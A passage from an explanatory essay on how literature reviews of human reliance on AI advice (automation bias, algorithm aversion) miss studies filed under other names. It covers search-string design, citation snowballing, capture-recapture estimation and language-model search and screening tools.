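The wider literature also has evidence that experience reduces automation bias. Sánchez reports figures from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists were less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The difference was about 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists, 57 for moderately experienced ones and 37 for very experienced ones. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias.

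Not every study fits that conclusion. Romeo and Conti report that the radiologists in Gaube's experiment rated advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from AI, but relied on it anyway. They also cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which found that experience may reduce overreliance without preventing it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for patient safety professionals, calls the evidence on experience conflicting.

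A hospital manager deciding who should use a new AI system could therefore read in one review that few people have studied expertise, and in another that experience is the best protection available. But the studies support the view that experience often helps, although experienced staff still make serious errors when the AI is wrong.

### Does a deliberate limit solve the problem?

Eckhardt and colleagues deliberately limited their search to AI and the word "reliance", which is a good defence of their conclusions about how researchers use that concept.

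The defence doesn't work for a claim that researchers have neglected a subject. Evidence about the effect of a radiologist's experience is just as relevant when the paper uses the term "automation bias" as when it uses "reliance". The survey supports only the narrower claim that few studies describing their subject as AI reliance have tested the effect of expertise. A researcher who read the broader claim might spend a grant repeating work that radiologists have already done.

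Romeo and Conti's query required the word "professional", which favours studies of people at work. Their review can therefore show that studies of experts exist, but not how common they are in the field as a whole.

### When a name states the result

The terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" each name a result, whereas "reliance" can describe a study whatever it found. Researchers who find that people prefer algorithms have less reason to describe their paper with the phrase "algorithm aversion", so a search for that phrase may favour studies that found aversion.

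Suppose there are 100 relevant studies, and a reviewer searches for "algorithm aversion".

| Result | All studies | Share that use the phrase | Studies found | Share of studies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | 40 | 80% | 32 | 65% |
| Appreciation | 35 | 20% | 7 | 14% |
| Neither | 25 | 40% | 10 | 20% |
| **Total** | **100** | | **49** | |

The reviewer would conclude that about two-thirds of studies find aversion, when the true share is 40%. Appreciation would look rare, although it is almost as common as aversion.

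The error arises because a study's result affects its chance of being in the sample, not simply because 51 studies are missing. If the reviewer had found 49 of the 100 studies at random, about 40% of them would have shown aversion on average. Searching more databases for the same phrase wouldn't help, since the same kinds of study would be missing from each.

Combining the results statistically wouldn't help either. Suppose that all the studies are the same size, and that each has an effect of −0.5 if it found aversion, 0.5 if it found appreciation and 0 if it found neither. The average is −0.03 across all 100 studies but −0.26 across the 49 that the search found, so the reviewer would report a small aversion where there was almost none. The average in the 2025 meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues was −0.21, so a bias of this kind could be as large as the effects researchers are trying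 to measure. This doesn't mean that the search for that meta-analysis had the same bias.

The problem resembles publication bias, in which studies with unwelcome or unclear results are never published. But the studies missed here were published, so a reviewer can still find them by searching with other terms.

### Papers that name aversion to dispute it

The example assumes that only 20% of the studies finding appreciation mention algorithm aversion. The real share could be much higher, because researchers who find appreciation often present it as a challenge to earlier work on aversion. For instance, Hou and Jung (2021) name both appreciation and aversion in the title of a paper that tries to reconcile them.

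If 80% of the appreciation studies used the phrase "algorithm aversion", the search would find 28 of them instead of seven, and 70 studies in total. Of those 70, 46% found aversion, which is fairly close to the true 40%. The size of the bias therefore depends on how often each group of researchers uses the phrase in the parts of a record that the database searches.

"Automation bias" is another name that states a result, so researchers who don't find the bias might avoid the term. Romeo and Conti's list of 35 studies allows a small test of this. They identify three studies that found no evidence of the bias, and one of these has "automation bias" in its title, as do seven of the other 32. There is no sign in these counts that researchers drop the term when they don't find the effect, but three studies are too few to tell. Studies that avoided the term altogether would also have been less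 likely to get onto the list, which makes the test partly circular.

Eckhardt's search may have had a similar problem. Four of the 71 titles contain "overreliance" but none contains "underreliance", although the search included both terms. Researchers who find that people reject good advice may prefer to call it "algorithm aversion", which was not a search term. If so, the survey includes too few studies of underreliance.

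### Which conclusions would survive a wider search?

Missed studies are unlikely to overturn a finding that something can happen. For example, experienced radiologists sometimes follow wrong ratings that they believe come from AI. Missed studies could show only that this is rarer than it seems, or that it happens mainly under certain conditions.

Missed studies are also fairly unlikely to overturn the effect of a change tested within a randomised experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues found that more people chose a model when they could adjust its forecasts. Other studies might show that this doesn't work for every task, but the experiment's result doesn't depend on which studies a reviewer finds.

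Conclusions are more convincing when reviewers reach them using different search words and mostly different studies. One such conclusion is that research grew rapidly after 2021. Another is that explaining an AI system's advice doesn't reliably improve decisions. Romeo and Conti found that explanations are often insufficient, and Eckhardt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with inconclusive results.

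Eckhardt et al. and Mahmud et al. also agree that researchers have paid little attention to the task. Lyell and Coiera's review qualifies this by linking automation bias to tasks where the automation is hard to verify. But Lyell and Coiera compared tasks across experiments, so there may still be few experiments in which researchers deliberately varied the task.

Claims that something is new, rare or absent are much less secure, since a few missed studies can overturn them. Estimates of a result's frequency are also much less secure, especially when the search terms name that result.

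A conclusion that something has no effect is also easily overturned when it rests on one or two studies. Romeo and Conti write that no empirical evidence supports holding people accountable as a way to reduce automation bias, and cite the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. Their review only covered studies from 2015 onward, so it excluded an earlier flight-simulation experiment in which responsibility did reduce errors.

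Romeo and Conti also conclude that risk does not significantly influence automation bias, relying largely on one experiment with 40 people. Filiz and colleagues found that more people rejected a better algorithm when a failure could do serious harm, but they published this as research on algorithm aversion, a term missing from Romeo and Conti's query. This finding suggests that risk can affect whether people rely on a machine, which someone who read only the automation bias review would be unlikely to learn. It doesn't refute Romeo and Conti's conclusion, because rejecting good advice and failing to check bad advice are different errors.

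## How can a search find studies under other names?

To find studies from every field that examines machine advice, a reviewer needs a search string that includes the terms those fields use. The reviewer can build it from three lists of words, one for the machine, one for what people do with its advice, and one for the decision they face. A study can then match any of several words in each list.

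### Building the search string

The search string below uses terms from nine fields. Quotation marks keep a phrase together, and an asterisk stands for any ending, so `algorithm*` also matches "algorithms" and "algorithmic".

| Block | Terms |
|---|---|
| Machine | `"artificial intelligence" OR AI OR "machine learning" OR "language model*" OR algorithm* OR automat* OR robot* OR computer* OR "decision aid*" OR "decision support" OR "statistical model*" OR alarm* OR alert*` |
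| Behaviour | `rely OR relies OR relied OR relying OR relian* OR overrel* OR underrel* OR "over-rel*" OR overtrust OR undertrust OR complacen* OR misuse OR disuse OR overrid* OR "advice taking" OR "weight of advice" OR discount* OR resist*` |
| Setting | `decision* OR judgment* OR judgement* OR advice OR advis* OR recommendation* OR diagnos* OR forecast*` |
| Names | `"automation bias" OR "automation complacency" OR "algorithm* aversion" OR "algorithm* appreciation" OR "AI aversion" OR "judgmental adjustment*" OR "alert fatigue" OR "selective adherence"` |

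The full search is

(machine AND behaviour AND setting) OR names.

Truncation, which means replacing the end of a word with an asterisk, saves typing but can return many irrelevant papers. `rel*` would match "rely" and "reliance", but also "relevant", "related" and "relative", which occur in a large share of all abstracts. Even `reli*` matches "reliable" and "reliability", which are common in papers on AI. It is safer to list the forms of "rely" and truncate only after a distinctive beginning. For example, `overrel*` finds "overreliance", "overrely" and "overrelied", and very little else.

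Hyphenated words need a separate check. Some databases split "over-rely" into two words, so a search for `rely` finds it. Others treat it as one word, so the reviewer also needs `"over-rel*"`. Some databases also don't accept an asterisk inside a phrase, so it's worth trying each form on a paper known to contain it.

The setting block is meant to filter out other uses of "reliance" and "rely". A paper about an AI system's reliance on data, for example, is less likely to mention advice or judgment. Some irrelevant papers will still pass, such as one on diagnostic software that relies on labelled scans. The block also excludes some relevant studies. If 90% of those that match the machine and behaviour blocks also contain a setting word, the setting block excludes the other 10%.

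The names don't need to be combined with other terms using AND, because each one either implies both a machine and a behaviour or is rare enough outside this subject to keep irrelevant results manageable. An abstract on automation bias in mammography might otherwise mention only "readers" and "suggestions", and would fail the behaviour block. "Complacency" and "discounting" have many uses that involve no machine, so they stay in the blocks.

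Every added search term increases reading time. The University of Newcastle's *develop a search strategy* gives a screening rate of 60–120 abstracts an hour. At that rate, the 1,337 records in Eckhardt's search would take 11–22 hours to screen, and the 5,721 in the search by Schaschek and colleagues would take 48–95 hours, less any time saved by removing duplicates.

Before adding a term, a reviewer can estimate whether it is worth the extra reading. Searching for "(new string) NOT (old string)" shows only the records that the term adds, and a random sample of them gives a rough estimate of precision, the share that are relevant. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating precision this way for whole searches. Suppose adding "rely" and its other verb forms brings in 3,000 extra records, and two of a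 random 200 are relevant. The reviewer would then find about 30 more studies in 25–50 hours of reading, or one every 50–100 minutes. That might be worthwhile for a large review but not for a student with only a month to spare.

A standard database search is sometimes impractical when the relevant terms are common words. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to 'Low alcohol'* (2017) looked for studies of product labels that use words like "low", "light" and "reduced". It judged a standard database search unworkable and instead used simpler keyword searches with extensive citation tracking.

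### Testing the string on known papers

The reviewer can check the search string against a list of papers it should find. Lagisz and colleagues recommend collecting this list before writing the string, from sources such as earlier reviews, colleagues' suggestions and citations rather than the databases to be searched.

The check takes a few minutes. Most papers have a DOI, a permanent identification number. The reviewer joins the DOIs of the test papers with OR, runs that search, and removes any test paper that the database doesn't contain. The reviewer then searches for "(main string) AND (DOI string)" to see which of the remaining test papers the main string finds. The share it finds is its relative recall, an estimate of its true recall. Searching for "(DOI string) NOT (main string)" lists the papers it missed, and the reviewer reads their titles and abstracts to see which words the string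 lacks.

The choice of test papers matters more than the arithmetic. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computational pathology, and the nine-country survey by Horowitz and Kahn come from different fields, but both have "automation bias" in the title. A list of such papers would make any search string containing that phrase look excellent. A harder list includes papers that use each field's own terms. The table below uses a list of this kind and applies the model string to titles only.

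| Paper | Wording in the title | What matches |
|---|---|---|
| Commerford and colleagues (accounting) | "auditor reliance on artificial intelligence" | Machine and behaviour, not setting |
| Robinette and colleagues (robotics) | "overtrust of robots" | Machine and behaviour, not setting |
| Longoni and colleagues (marketing) | "resistance to medical artificial intelligence" | Machine and behaviour, not setting |
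| van der Sijs and colleagues (medicine) | "overriding of drug safety alerts" | Machine and behaviour, not setting |
| Dratsch and colleagues (medicine) | "automation bias" | A name |
| Fildes and colleagues (forecasting) | "judgmental adjustments" | A name |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (hiring) | "selective adherence" | A name |
| Yang and colleagues (human-computer interaction) | "appropriate trust in machine learning" | Machine only |
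| Agarwal and colleagues (economics) | "human expertise with artificial intelligence" | Machine only |

The full string matches three of the nine titles, or seven if the reviewer drops the setting block. Eckhardt's string matches only the accounting paper. The seven matches overstate how well the model string performs, because several of the string's words come from these papers. This is why the reviewer collects the test list first.

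The string would do better in a real search than the table shows, because an abstract will often contain the missing "decision" or "advice". If the string still missed the four papers with their abstracts included, the reviewer could require a setting word only with vague terms such as "rely" and accept "overtrust" without one. Adding "appropriate trust" would recover Yang's paper. Agarwal's title has no word for following or rejecting advice, so the reviewer can find that paper only through its abstract or a citation. When no sensible term would catch a paper, Lagisz and colleagues advise reporting this as a limitation of the search.

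A test list gives only a rough estimate of a search string's recall. If a string finds 16 of 20 test papers, its relative recall is 80%. But with so few papers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, even if the 20 were a random sample of the literature, which they never are. Nobody has established how long a list should be. Lagisz and colleagues report that people who developed standard search filters for particular types of study used between 15 and 1,347 papers. Overall recall can also hide differences between fields. A string that finds 18 of 20 papers from computer science and two of ten from medicine has a recall of 67%, but a review based on it would include few medical studies.

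### Following citations from every field

Citations can lead to studies that no search string would find. Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, traced where the 495 sources in one of their own reviews came from. The review covered how innovations spread through health services, a subject that 13 research traditions had studied, so the search problem was much like that of finding studies on AI reliance.

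The searches they had planned in advance found 30% of the sources, snowballing found 51%, and personal knowledge and contacts found 24% (some sources turned up in more than one way). Each useful paper took about 40 minutes to find by searching databases, about 15 minutes by following citations forward, and nine hours by searching journals by hand. They couldn't time the backward search, which had the greatest yield, because they did it while reading.

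These percentages come from a single review by people who already knew the subject. A review of one medical treatment needs less snowballing. Greenhalgh and Peacock mention that a single specialised register contained 79% of the studies in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

Wohlin (2014), in *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies*, tested whether snowballing could replace a database search. He repeated a review of methods for predicting how much work a software project will take, which two teams had done independently using databases. A quick Google Scholar search gave him 13 candidates, and he kept three. Following their references and citations added seven papers, the next round added one, and a third round added none. The 11 papers were the same ones the database reviews had found.

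Wohlin acknowledges that this was an easy case. The papers cited each other so densely that starting from any one of them would have led to all the rest. He also remembered roughly how many papers to expect. He advises choosing starting papers from every research community that might have studied the question, to avoid missing clusters of papers that the others don't cite.

A search on AI reliance should start with a few papers from each field in the table of names, both old and new, by different research groups. For example, it could start with the 2015 aversion paper, an alert-override review and a robot study, which come from three separate fields. The reviewer should record which field each new paper comes from. If two rounds of citation searching from the medical papers don't lead to a forecasting paper, the forecasting literature needs its own starting papers.

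Wohlin recommends repeating the search until a round adds nothing, whereas Eckhardt and colleagues describe a single round. Wohlin also warns against rejecting papers by title alone. He would have missed five of his eleven papers if he had been strict about titles. This risk is greater in a field where papers on "disuse" and "egocentric discounting" may both be relevant.

Because terms and keywords differed across disciplines, Chugunova and Sele mostly worked through reference lists and searched journals by hand. They arrived at 118 experiments from fields as different as marketing, neuroscience and aeronautics. They also included unpublished working papers, partly to guard against publication bias.

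Chugunova and Sele searched broadly enough to put algorithm aversion and automation bias side by side, but a reader can't repeat such a search or calculate its recall. They call their list "by no means exhaustive". The method suits a review meant to connect fields better than one meant to count how often something happens.

### Estimating what is still missing

The overlap between two searches on the same subject gives a rough estimate of how many studies both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably included about 30% of the fish in the lake.

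Suppose one search finds 50 relevant studies, another finds 60, and 15 studies are in both. The second search found 15 of the first search's 50, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all relevant studies, its 60 studies are 30% of the total, so the total is

50 × 60 / 15 = 200.

The reviewer has 50 + 60 − 15 = 95 of them, and about 105 are missing.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, give a corrected formula for small numbers. With *M* and *n* for the finds of the two searches and *m* for the overlap, it is

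N = (M + 1)(n + 1)/(m + 1) − 1,

which here gives about 193. Their formula for the uncertainty puts the total between roughly 128 and 259. The number of missing studies could therefore be as low as 33 or as high as 164.

Both formulas assume that the searches are independent, meaning that a study found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If the searches tend to find the same studies, the estimate is too low. Suppose 400 relevant studies exist, but only 200 use the word "reliance", and both searches look for that word. They might find 50 and 60 of those 200, with 15 in common. The estimate would be 200 instead of 400, because neither search could find the studies that don't use the word.

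If the searches tend to find different studies, the estimate of the total is too high. A search for "automation bias" in a medical database might find 50 studies and one for "algorithm aversion" in a business database 60, with only five in common, which would give an estimate of 50 × 60 / 5 = 600. If the searches share no studies, the simple formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

The reviews compared earlier show both problems. Eckhardt's survey has 71 studies, Romeo and Conti's review has 20 from the same period, and seven are in both. The simple formula gives a total of about 203, of which the two reviews together include 84. But the estimate is too high because Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers, and too low because the two teams shared search terms. It suggests that many studies are missing, but it shouldn't be treated as a count. Two searches with the same inclusion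 rules and deliberately different methods, such as a database search and snowballing, would give a better estimate.

The technique works best on a narrow, well-defined target. Spoor and colleagues compared a database search with a hand search for randomised trials in one diabetes journal, and estimated that the two together had missed only two of 160. On a broader subject, the result depends on what the reviewer counts. Lane, Dykeman and colleagues (2013) estimated that their search had found 15% of the potentially available records but 79% of the studies that belonged in the review (38 of 48). Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) estimated that searching had found 1,246 of 1,838 candidate articles, and 42 of 49 at the full-text stage. A reviewer should therefore calculate the overlap after screening, using only the relevant studies.

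### Can AI tools find the missing names?

Software can help with several parts of a search, and the evidence for each part differs.

The oldest approach is to count which words often occur together in papers the reviewer already has, then add the common ones to the search string. Ready Research's *Systematic reviews involve one major trade-off* cites a 2016 study that compared a method of this kind with experts choosing the words themselves. The experts' strings missed 28 relevant citations across four reviews. But the software can suggest only words that appear in the starting papers. If those papers are about overreliance, it will suggest more compounds of "reliance". The starting set therefore has to include papers from each field, as it does for snowballing.

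Language models don't have this limit, because they are trained on far more text than the reviewer's starting papers. A reviewer can ask one what forecasters or auditors call the behaviour and get "judgmental adjustment" within seconds. Early tests of whole search strings written by models were discouraging. According to guidance from JBI, an organisation that develops methods for evidence reviews, a 2023 study found that ChatGPT's strings had lower recall and higher precision than the alternatives. A 2024 summary reported that ChatGPT invented index terms, though it was useful for suggesting synonyms.

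Newer results are better. The system in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Nasser and El-Hajj Fuleihan, 2026) breaks the review's aim into its parts (who was studied, what was done, what it was compared with and what was measured), lists concepts for each, expands the terms and then writes the search string. It reached an average recall of 0.9 on part of a standard dataset.

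An average of 0.9 would clearly improve on the 63% upper limit for Eckhardt's database search, but the two figures come from different tasks. The four parts of the question come from medicine, where treatments and diseases have fairly settled names. An average can also hide bad individual searches. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (2017) reports that, in ordinary searching, a set of three databases found 96% of references overall but had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% in any single review.

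Search by meaning doesn't rely on exact words. A language model turns each abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The query "people reject correct AI advice" could then find an abstract about radiologists who gave software too little weight, even if the two shared no words. But such a search ranks every record in the database, so its recall depends on where the reviewer stops reading. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026), a test collection for comparing search methods, sets the limit at 1,000 documents per query. It compares search by meaning with keyword ranking and with search strings written by GPT-4.1-mini, a small model by current standards, so its scores may understate what newer models can do.

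Tests of this kind can also undercount the relevant studies a tool finds, because they usually treat the studies that earlier reviewers included as the complete list. If those reviewers searched only for "reliance", a tool that finds a relevant paper on alert overrides gets no credit for it, and its measured precision may fall. To measure whether a tool finds studies under other names, researchers would need a test list compiled across fields, like the one a careful reviewer uses to check a search string.

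Language models can also screen what a search returns. This could change the economics of a wide search, because the main argument against adding "rely" is the cost of reading thousands of extra abstracts. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, review 34 papers on the use of these models for finding and screening literature. (They found the 34 with an ordinary string of search words, which returned 1,589 records.)

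Screening can't recover studies that the search missed, and it can lose more. If a search string finds 80% of the relevant studies and a screening model keeps 95% of those, the review ends up with 76%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a screening model, because when 3% of the records are relevant, a model that rejects everything is 97% accurate. A reviewer who uses a model should report how many relevant studies it wrongly rejected in a sample that people also read. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) gives fuller recommendations for assessing these models.

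Embeddings can also compare the concepts themselves. In 2016, information-systems researchers built an early tool to detect when two differently named constructs referred to the same thing. They tested six designs against experts' decisions, and the best one combined two existing language-processing methods. In newer work led by Wulff, embeddings of personality questionnaires predicted how people's scores on different measures would be related and flagged misleading names. Wulff and Mata propose this kind of comparison for all of psychology.

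In a literature search, a reviewer could enter a definition of underreliance and see which other definitions lie close to it. "Disuse" and "advice discounting" ought to be among them, and the reviewer could add to the search string any other terms that appear. The results so far concern questionnaires, though, so they don't show how many extra studies this would find. For now, these tools are best treated as a source of candidate words, each of which the reviewer can try on the test list in a minute or two.

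### What authors can do

Authors can save later reviewers much of this work by mentioning other common names in the abstract. One sentence is enough, such as "We measured how often participants followed correct and incorrect AI advice (overreliance and underreliance, also studied as automation bias and algorithm aversion)." The title of the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues already includes "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion". Adding "reliance on AI" to the abstract would let readers who search for that term find it too. Authors should add only names whose definitions their study meets, because otherwise searches will return mislabelled studies.

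Authors can also report behaviour by its four outcomes, with the number of cases each is based on. When participants answer before seeing the advice, the most useful table gives the number of cases and switches for every combination of right or wrong first answer and right or wrong advice. Anyone can then calculate the agreement rate, the switch rate or either kind of error, whatever the authors called it. Such a table would have shown how many of the West Point trials coded as aversion were cases in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. If participants gave no first answer, authors can report final answers separately for right and wrong advice, and include those of a group that had no advice.

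Kahn and colleagues also suggest that future experiments test for omission errors and let people actively dismiss a recommendation, which would be clearer evidence of aversion than an unchanged answer.

### What reviewers can do, and when a narrow search is enough

Reviewers should publish the exact string for every database, the filters and the date. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and found that only 37 gave all their final strings, while 44 gave none or only vague information. Only one had a record of the versions tried. *PRISMA-S* (2021), a guideline for reporting literature searches, also describes searches as often poorly reported. Eckhardt and colleagues did much better than most. They printed their strings, so readers can see that the Scopus string had fewer AI terms than the others. Reviewers who test a string should also publish the test list, including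 the papers the string missed.

Not every review needs a search string with 50 terms. Raees and Papangelis were looking for a recent idea with a fairly stable name, and their strict inclusion rules would have excluded much of what a wider search found. A narrow search also leaves time to read carefully, and a tired reviewer with 6,000 abstracts will overlook some relevant ones.

Some evidence from outside this field supports the narrow approach. *search strategy development*, a guide to search methods, describes a review in which extensive database searching contributed little. The reviewers concluded that they could validly rely on contacting experts and looking for unpublished reports, supplemented by a precise database search. This is evidence for combining a short search string with other methods, but not for using one alone.

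Lagisz and colleagues find no agreed threshold for recall. Some reviewers would accept missing 5% of relevant studies, while others want them all. A short search string may be enough for a review that only aims to show that something happens, but not for one that will claim a result is common or a subject is neglected.

A reviewer with limited time should probably add the names block first, because phrases such as "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" are distinctive and should bring in few irrelevant records for each useful one. The reviewer can then snowball from two or three papers in each field. The verbs "rely" and "relies", which Eckhardt and colleagues left out, can wait until a sample of the extra records shows that they are worth the time to screen.
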